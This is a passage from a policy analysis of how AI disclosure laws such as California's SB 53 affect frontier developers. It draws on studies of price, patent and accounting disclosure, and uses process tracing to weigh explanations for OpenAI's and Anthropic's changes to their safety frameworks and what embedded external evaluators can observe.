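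Any rise in rivals' usage in June could instead overstate what a predictable 30-day review would do. A sudden order shows customers that any model can disappear overnight, so they may sign up with a second supplier as insurance. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, points out that universities, health systems and banks now depend on suppliers that the government could switch off. A review with a published timetable would give customers less reason to add a second supplier, because they could plan around it.

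## What studies of disclosure rules in other industries found

Researchers have studied disclosure rules in other industries using years of data on thousands of firms, with mixed results. Publishing prices raised them in some markets and lowered them in others. Earlier publication of patents was followed by more research, while forcing companies to publish their accounts led to fewer innovating firms. These results give an idea of how large such effects can be and what they depend on, but they don't show how SB 53 affects AI developers.

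### Prices in markets with few sellers

In October 1993, Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual plants charged for ready-mixed concrete. Producers had always posted list prices but gave customers large, confidential discounts. The authority expected builders to use the information to shop around, which would push prices down.

Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, followed the 18 plants whose prices the authority published. Between January and October 1994, the average price of the two published grades rose by 19%, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%. The authority released its first figures on 8 April. Around Aarhus, prices at the four main plants rose by 20–25% between April and July. Those plants' prices had differed from their average by up to 30%, but the differences shrank to 2–4% and the deepest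 discounts disappeared.

A seller that secretly undercuts its rivals wins customers until the rivals find out. Publishing prices helps rivals find out and respond, so undercutting is less profitable and prices stay high. Albaek and colleagues think this happened in Denmark.

The researchers acknowledge that their main difficulty was having nothing to compare these prices with. The authority would not share its earlier data, and no public data existed for regions where it did not publish prices. Danish construction was also recovering from a recession, which could have raised prices anyway. The researchers doubt that the recovery explains much of the increase, because the plants had spare capacity and cement, the main raw material, had become cheaper. The authority stopped publishing the prices in December 1996.

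From March 2012, Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of any change. Santiago's region joined first, and the rest of the country followed in stages until July. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) compared stations already on the website with those not yet on it, using data from six cities from 2010 to 2013. The website raised stations' margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price plus tax, by about 9%.

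The effect differed greatly between neighbourhoods, with margins rising by around 12% in the poorest and falling by 4% in the richest. Luco explains this with a model in which disclosure has two opposing effects. Stations detect a rival's price cut sooner, which makes cutting prices less attractive. But when drivers compare prices, cutting them becomes more attractive because a cheaper station draws more customers. Records from a smartphone app fit the model. Margins at first rose and then fell as the number of price searches near a station increased.

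The Chilean study's weakness is that stations joined the website in only four groups. Luco used a statistical method designed for few groups, but four groups still provide little information about how much margins vary by chance. The study also had no comparison group after July 2012, when every station was on the website. Before then, the regression partly used stations already on the website as controls, which makes the 9% estimate too low if the website's effect was still growing.

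### Fuel prices in Germany

Germany's version of the same policy seems to have lowered prices. Since September 2013, German filling stations have had to report every price change to a central database, which supplies smartphone apps. In *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023) used synthetic difference-in-differences to compare thousands of German stations with stations in France, which had required similar reports since 2007. They found that the rule cut petrol prices by 2.7% and diesel prices by 1.8%. The effect was strongest in the first five months and then settled at 1% to 2%.

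German stations already knew their rivals' prices, because the big oil companies made their stations check competitors several times a day. The database therefore mainly informed drivers. This also fits the difference between the two fuels. Diesel drivers drive about twice as far each year and were already more likely to use price apps, so they learned less from the database.

The study has two weaknesses. Its 95% confidence interval for petrol, 2.6% to 2.8%, is very narrow because the calculation treats stations as the units, yet only one country changed its rule. The source of the German price data also changed when the rule began, from users of an app to the official database. Montag and colleagues argue that stations posing as users would have reported mainly low prices, so the true fall may be larger than their estimate. They also found a fall in official national averages, which don't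 have this problem.

Other researchers have studied the same German rule:

- Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth (2017), in *The impact of the market transparency unit for fuels on gasoline*, used a panel of 27 European countries and found that petrol and diesel prices rose.
- Horvath, in *Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, studied 6,834 German stations and found that margins fell by 1–2 cents a litre.
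- Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025), in *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, used data from 2005 to 2018 and found that prices fell by 2–3 cents a litre.

Ralf Dewenter co-wrote both the study that found a rise and the later one that found a fall. The choice of comparison countries doesn't explain the disagreement, since Montag and colleagues also used the rest of the European Union as a control group and still found a fall. On balance the fall looks real. But a single study of a handful of AI developers would be weak evidence, given that economists can disagree about the direction of an effect even in a market with more than 14,000 stations and daily prices.

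Bernhardt and colleagues found no notable price change from France's transparency rules. In Austria, a 2011 law first lowered the price of standard petrol, but later transparency measures more than reversed the fall.

Taking information away from sellers can also weaken competition. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied petrol retailers that could all see detailed data on one another's prices. After an antitrust settlement, one retailer lost access, and competition weakened.

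### Patents and company accounts

Patent rules make firms disclose how their inventions work, which is closer than prices are to what AI developers want to keep secret. Until 2000, the United States disclosed a patent application only when it granted the patent, about three and a half years after filing on average. The American Inventors Protection Act required applications filed from 29 November 2000 to be published 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing it would harm inventors.

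Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, took 316,563 US applications and paired each with a "twin", an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. Europe already published after 18 months, so its rule did not change. The estimate is

(change in citations to US patents) − (change in citations to their European twins)

Because the twins describe the same invention, differences in quality cancel out. Later inventors cited the US patents 14.7% more often in the ten years after publication. Highly similar patents overlapped less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that inventors saw rivals' work earlier and avoided duplicating it.

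The researchers also compared companies by how much sooner the act made their patents public. Companies with a speedup about 16 months larger than others' raised their research spending by 4%. According to the 2023 journal version, this result applies to publicly traded companies.

A weakness of the twin design is that the European twin had already made the invention public, so publishing the US version could have an effect only if American inventors had overlooked the European one. Hegde and colleagues cite evidence that inventors mostly draw on local patents, and argue that their estimate is therefore conservative. The act changed other parts of patent law at the same time, and applicants who did not seek patents abroad could opt out of early publication.

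Rules on company accounts appear to have had the opposite effect on many firms. EU law requires limited-liability companies to publish financial statements, but countries can exempt smaller private firms from most of this duty, and each country sets its own size limits. In *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019) used these limits to compare industries in up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018.

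The researchers took each industry's mix of firm sizes across Europe, calculated what share of firms would exceed each country's size limits for reporting, and tested whether innovation was lower where that share was higher. Comparing the actual shares of firms that must report would be misleading, because successful industries have larger firms and therefore more firms above the limits. Requiring another 10% of an industry's firms to report reduced the share of firms that innovate by about 5%, for example from 40% to 38%.

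Total spending on innovation did not fall, because a few firms, most of them larger, spent more. Breuer and colleagues think small firms' accounts revealed profitable niches to larger competitors. They found a similar pattern in Germany, which had barely enforced its reporting duty until a reform in 2007. After the reform, fewer firms innovated in the affected local markets, but total spending on innovation in those markets also fell.

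The main uncertainty is why innovation shifted towards large firms. Small firms may be more vulnerable when they disclose, or innovation may have moved away from whichever firms the rule newly covered. The largest firms had to report under every country's limits, so the study compares smaller firms that had to report with smaller firms that did not, which leaves both explanations possible.

Legal protection may help explain why the patent and accounting rules had different effects. A published patent application can lead to an exclusive right, and the 1999 act let inventors claim royalties for use of the invention between publication and grant. A company that publishes its profits gets no such protection. The two studies differ in many other ways, though, so this explanation is only plausible.

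### Disclosing the use of AI on Kickstarter

The largest study of an AI disclosure requirement concerns people who use AI rather than develop it. In August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to state whether and how their projects used AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) studied 35,832 projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024. It compared projects whose descriptions contained AI-related words with all other projects, before and after the policy.

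Funds raised by the AI-related projects fell by 39.8% relative to the others (95% confidence interval roughly 28% to 50%), and the number of backers fell by 23.9%. The declines were smaller for projects whose disclosures were specific and seemed sincere, and larger for projects in which AI did most of the creative work.

Identifying projects by keyword makes the result hard to interpret. The keywords picked out 14.9% of all projects, but after the policy took effect, only 5.9% of projects disclosed any use of AI. Most of the "covered" projects seem to have disclosed nothing. Some may only have mentioned AI in passing, and others may have ignored the policy. Backers could also have become more sceptical of AI in general during the year after August 2023, which would have hurt these projects even without a disclosure rule. The two groups had moved in parallel during the previous year, but that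 doesn't rule out this explanation.

The study also measures how customers reacted, not how competitors did. A backer may be surprised to learn that AI drew a board game's illustrations, but OpenAI's customers already know that its product is AI.

### What carries over to AI developers

| Rule | Information disclosed | Who discloses | How soon rivals can respond | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
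| Danish concrete | Prices actually paid | 18 plants | At the next order | Authority gathered the prices itself |
| Chilean petrol | Pump prices | Stations, mostly of four brands | Usually within a week | Regulator enforces a 15-minute limit |
| German fuel | Pump prices | About 14,600 stations | Within a day | Stations must report to a central database |
| US patents | How inventions work | Most patent applicants | Over years | Patent office publishes automatically |
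| EU accounts | Profits, costs and strategy | Limited-liability companies above a size limit | Over years, by entering a niche | Weak in Germany until 2007 |
| Kickstarter | Use of AI in a project | Creators who use AI | Not studied | Platform asks when a creator submits a project |
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | Four developers fairly certainly, perhaps seven | At the next release, about three months later | Up to $1 million per violation; none sought so far |

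SB 53 doesn't require AI companies to disclose prices, so the Danish and Chilean figures can't predict what those companies will charge. The same mechanism could still apply to testing. If reports quickly exposed a developer that cut its testing, the developer would gain less by cutting it, much as speeding up brings less benefit in Fudenberg and Koh's model when rivals can see it. Danish builders lost money when concrete producers stopped undercutting one another, but the public might benefit if AI developers stopped undercutting one another on safety.

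Developers would need precise information to match each other's testing times. The Danish competition authority provided precise information about concrete by publishing invoice prices for two standard grades. Under SB 53, developers summarise their assessments in their own words, so a competitor often couldn't tell whether testing took 30 days or 40.

Disclosure also has less effect when people already know most of what it reveals. In the model that Montag and colleagues use,

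rise in the share of informed buyers = share the information reaches × (1 − share already informed)

If the information reaches 30% of buyers, the informed share rises by 24 percentage points when 20% were already informed, but by only 6 when 80% were. This is another reason to expect a small effect from SB 53, which largely wrote existing practice into law.

The shift in innovation towards large firms that Breuer and colleagues found may not recur under SB 53. If innovation moves away from whichever firms a rule newly covers, SB 53 would shift it away from the largest developers, because the law exempts smaller ones from most duties. If disclosure hurts small firms because they are vulnerable, SB 53 should cause little shift. California's law on training data, AB 2013, is a closer parallel because it covers small developers too. But multiplying the 5% result by ten to predict the effect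 of covering every firm would extrapolate far beyond the differences between countries that produced the estimate.

The patent result is the least likely to carry over to AI developers. It depends on competitors learning technical details they could not get otherwise, and the researchers counted citations over ten years. SB 53 lets developers keep their training methods secret, and within months a newer model often replaces the one a report describes. A rule that forced developers to publish those methods would be closer to patent disclosure, but it would give them no exclusive rights in return.

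The date when enforcement begins can be a better starting point for a study than the date when a rule becomes law. Many companies ignored Germany's reporting duty when it first became law, and Breuer and colleagues looked for a change when enforcement began. For the EU's AI Act, the equivalent date may be August 2026, when fines became possible, and for SB 53 it may be the date of the first penalty.

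The time it takes firms to adapt varies even more. Danish concrete prices jumped within months, and the fall in German fuel prices was largest in the first five months. Research cited by Luco found that petrol stations in Perth, Australia, that had to announce the next day's prices took twelve years to learn to coordinate through the announcements. An evaluation covering eleven months of SB 53 could therefore find an effect that will fade, or miss one that has not yet begun.

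### From estimates to a prior range

These studies can help an analyst set a prior range, meaning the effects that seem plausible before any data on the rule itself, but they can't provide a forecast for AI developers. The simplest studies to compare are those that measured the same outcome, such as three studies of fuel prices that allow a comparison of margins. Margins rose by 9% in Chile. In Germany, Horvath's 1–2 cents amount to a fall of about 14% from the average petrol margin of 10.7 cents. On Italian motorways, signs showing the prices at nearby stations cut margins by 20%, according to a study that Luco cites.

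The average of the three is −8%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The range for a new market is

average ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/number of markets)

where t depends on the number of markets and on how certain the analyst wants to be. For an 80% range from three markets, t is 1.89, which gives −42% to +25%. The range is wide because there are only three markets. It would be a reasonable starting point for a rule that made AI developers publish the discounts they give large customers, and it does not reveal whether their margins would rise or fall.

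No study here measured anything like a release interval, so a prior range for that outcome has to be cruder. An analyst could build one in four steps:

1. List the size of each effect on firms' behaviour, ignoring its direction. The figures are about 17% for Danish prices, 9%, 14% and 20% for the three fuel margins, 4% for research spending after the patent act, and 5% for the share of innovating firms.
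2. Calculate a typical size. The square root of the average squared effect is 13%.
3. Apply it to the outcome. For a release interval of 90 days, 13% is about 12 days.
4. Centre the range on zero, because the direction is unknown, and treat the 12 days as a standard deviation. The 95% range is then about −23 to +23 days.

The list mixes different outcomes, and its last two figures depend on how much exposure to the rule the researchers counted as one unit. These are reasons to widen the range. But much of what SB 53 requires was already public, which is a reason to narrow it. If that halved the law's effect, the standard deviation would be 6 days and the range about −12 to +12 days. The analyst should publish both versions of the range before looking at release dates.

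The prior range then determines how far a noisy estimate should change the analyst's mind. If the estimate and the prior both follow a normal distribution,

weight on the new estimate = prior variance / (prior variance + squared standard error)

Suppose a study of five covered and three uncovered developers estimates that the law added 20 days to the release interval, with a standard error of 15 days. With a prior standard deviation of 12 days, the weight on that estimate is 144/(144 + 225), or 0.39, so the best guess becomes about 8 days. With a prior standard deviation of 6 days, it becomes about 3 days. A claim that SB 53 had added 60 days to every release would be far outside both prior ranges, and data from eight developers could not provide enough evidence for it.

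## Using company documents and testimony to test explanations

Because there are so few AI developers, an analyst may learn more from studying one decision closely than from comparing averages. Process tracing uses dated documents and testimony to work out what caused a particular event, such as a company weakening a safety commitment. It can show whether a rule influenced one developer's decision, but it can't measure the rule's average effect on the developers it covers.

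### What each explanation should leave behind

The method has four steps:

1. List the rival explanations, including ones that seem unlikely.
2. Work out what each would leave in the record if it were true.
3. Search for all of that evidence, including evidence against the favoured explanation.
4. Ask how much likelier each finding is under one explanation than under another.

Suppose a developer cuts its testing from 40 days to 25 after a disclosure rule takes effect, and an analyst suspects that managers wanted fewer bad results to publish. This explanation requires that the managers expected the rule when they decided on the cut. Meeting minutes showing that they decided before anyone had thought of the rule would refute it. Minutes showing a later decision would barely support it, because managers hurrying to match a rival could have made the same decision on the same day. Political scientists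 call this check a hoop test because an explanation that fails it must be rejected.

A memo proposing to drop a test because the company would have to publish the result would be "smoking gun" evidence of a motive to avoid disclosure, since hardly anything else would lead someone to write it. Failing to find such a memo is only weak evidence against that motive, because managers may not write such things down.

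Zhu applies similar reasoning to companies' accounts of their framework revisions. If companies omitted changes only because specialists lose track of one another's work, they would omit strengthened commitments as often as weakened ones, but they omit weakened ones more often.

### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the update:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the explanation is true / its probability if the explanation is false)

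Suppose an analyst gives an explanation a probability of 0.3 and then finds a document that is four times as likely to exist if the explanation is true as if it is false. The old odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and multiplying them by four gives new odds of about 1.71. The new probability is 1.71/2.71, or about 0.63.

A second document of the same strength would raise the probability to 0.87 if it were independent of the first, but sources inside one company rarely are. Suppose an executive would name a certain cause with probability 0.8 if it was the real one and 0.2 if it was not. A second executive has a 50% chance of simply repeating the first. Once the first has named the cause, the probability that the second will too is

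0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it was the real cause

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it was not

The second statement is therefore only 1.5 times as likely if the explanation is true as if it is false, so the explanation's probability rises from 0.63 to 0.72. If the second executive always repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.63.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that lets it adjust the safeguards it requires in a risk area if another frontier developer builds or releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information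 to prove that they are stronger. OpenAI mentioned the clause in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it the next day.

OpenAI may have feared losing ground to a less careful rival, wanted looser promises before a law could enforce them, or concluded that its safeguards achieve less once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. The clause's mention of rivals is not evidence for the first explanation, because the third also predicts it.

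OpenAI gives the third reason, arguing that such a release would raise the baseline risk and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that risk. But that argument alone gives OpenAI little reason to stay stricter than the rival, since a small extra margin of safety prevents little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI says it included this condition to avoid a race to the bottom on safety, so its drafters were thinking about competition.

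The timing of the update is weak evidence. According to The Decoder, it came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competitive pressure could explain the faster reviews, but so could advances in reasoning, which OpenAI says let it improve models more often with less training.

Regulation is the explanation that fits the evidence worst. In April 2025, SB 53 did not yet contain its disclosure duties, and New York's bill was six weeks old. The EU's AI Act was already law, but its duties for general-purpose models would not apply for almost four months. OpenAI responded to these laws in May 2026 with a separate document. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond legal requirements.

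The remaining explanations are rivalry and changed beliefs. The public texts can't separate them because OpenAI's argument about risk itself depends on what rivals do. Early drafts showing who proposed the clause, and why, might settle which explanation is right.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from stricter recommendations that it will not commit to following alone.

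Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It says this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic may have feared that a rival would overtake it during a pause, but the change was not a response to one doing so. Semafor reports that an executive gave TIME a similar reason, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This adds little evidence, because it is the same company explaining the same decision.

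An appendix to the policy is better evidence for rivalry. In it, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. "Highly capable" roughly means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company that only wanted to reduce its legal exposure, or that had lost faith in its thresholds, would have had little reason to make its promise depend on its rivals' progress. But the promise may constrain Anthropic little, because Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions hold. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still lists this appendix.

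Changed beliefs also played a part. When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic had therefore become less sure that it could tell when to stop, but it had not decided that its models were safer than it once feared. It also said that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, which would be a reason to drop the pledge even without rivals.

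SB 53 took effect 54 days before Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy. The law made safety frameworks enforceable, which gave companies a reason to weaken them. But Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so rewriting the voluntary policy may not have reduced its legal exposure much. In its announcement, Anthropic instead complained that governments have acted too slowly. If that explanation is right, the absence of regulation contributed to the change.

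An analyst could weigh this evidence by estimating how likely each finding would be under each explanation. The probabilities here are invented:

| Evidence | Rivalry | New legal duties | Changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives rivals' conduct as a reason | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| It promises to delay if it has a clear lead | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| It acts within two months of SB 53 taking effect | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

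If the three explanations start out equally likely, multiplying down each column and rescaling to sum to 100% gives probabilities of 73% for rivalry, 19% for legal duties and 8% for changed beliefs. But the first two findings come from the same document. If the first adds nothing once the analyst knows the second, the probability of rivalry falls to about 63%. The calculation also assumes that only one explanation is true, whereas Anthropic's account combines several.

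### Biases in the record

| Source | Main strength | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications for framework changes | Public and dated | The company picks its most respectable reason |
| Securities filings | The company can be liable for misleading investors | Lawyers list many possible risks, so mentioning a rule doesn't show that it mattered |
| Whistleblower reports | The writer may have seen the decision | People with a grievance may be likelier to report, and may know only part of the story |
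| Court records | They can include internal messages and sworn testimony | Each side selects what helps its case |
| Interviews | They can reveal motives that nobody wrote down | People reinterpret their past decisions, and companies may choose who speaks |

Dated documents can correct testimony. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third, but it had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025. When Obsolete asked why for its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson pointed to an October 2024 revision of the company's safety policy. However, the policy's current changelog lists the decision to drop the promise under March 2025. Both dates are before SB 53 included disclosure duties, so Anthropic was already loosening commitments without that law.

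California's suit against OpenAI illustrates the bias in court records. The state alleges an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If true, this would support rivalry as an explanation for OpenAI's decisions, but it is one side's accusation. Internal messages about launch dates would be much stronger evidence, if the case produces any.

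In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published two days after the state sued, OpenAI states that safety requirements introduced after the Hugging Face breach slow its releases, and that it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. If this is right, an analyst would be wrong to attribute a long gap between releases in autumn 2026 to SB 53 or the June executive order. But a company facing a lawsuit over safety has a reason to present any delay as caution, so an outsider would want to check the claim against internal records.

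### What embedded evaluators could see

A few outsiders now have access to such records. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. They could probably see when safety tests started and ended. It is less clear whether they can see launch plans, because their task is to assess risk.

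Independent evaluators may not be able to publish what they see. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. A developer could redact release schedules and testing times for the same reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

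METR can still contradict the company it reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will get selected checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), evaluation results and records of interventions in training. If these are dated, Apollo could estimate how long testing lasted after training ended. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.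 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Evidence about motives will be harder to get. A safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI also chooses which staff some assessors may interview and often approves the members of their teams. An assessor could therefore learn that testing lasted 25 days but not whether a rival's launch was the reason.

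These evaluators all arrived after SB 53 took effect, so they would have to reconstruct earlier testing times from old logs. Their presence may also lead a developer to test for longer. They could make publication easier by agreeing to release only the number of days each model spent in testing, and to wait until some months after its launch, when the figure would be less useful to rivals.

### Recording predictions in advance

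Critics of process tracing object that an analyst can fit a story to almost any record. Anthropic dropped its pledge soon after SB 53 took effect, which looks like a reaction to the law. But an analyst could have called the same decision anticipation if it had come in November 2025, or a delayed response if it had come in June 2026. If every date would have supported the explanation, the actual date is not evidence for it. Removing the date from the invented table lowers the probability of the legal-duties explanation from 19% to 11%.

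Analysts can reply by publishing their explanations, starting probabilities and weights before they search. They should also record where they will look and what they will conclude if they find nothing. Using Bayes' theorem means counting evidence against an explanation as well as evidence for it. In the earlier example, the suspected cause rises in probability from 0.3 to 0.63 if the first executive names it, so it must fall if the executive names a different cause, in this case to about 0.10.

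Analysts could do this with OpenAI's next framework. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Before reading the new version, an analyst could predict how the clause about rivals would change under each explanation. If fear of losing ground was the main motive, OpenAI would be more likely to drop the condition that an adjustment must not raise overall risk. If the argument about baseline risk was the real reason, OpenAI would be more likely to keep that condition and drop the duty to stay stricter than the rival.

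Registration can't help with documents the analyst has already read, including the 2025 and 2026 policies. For these, analysts can ask several people who don't know the outcome to set the weights, and report the full range of results. If their estimates of how much more likely a document is when an explanation is true than when it is false range from two to eight times, an explanation that starts with a probability of 0.3 rises to between 0.46 and 0.77.
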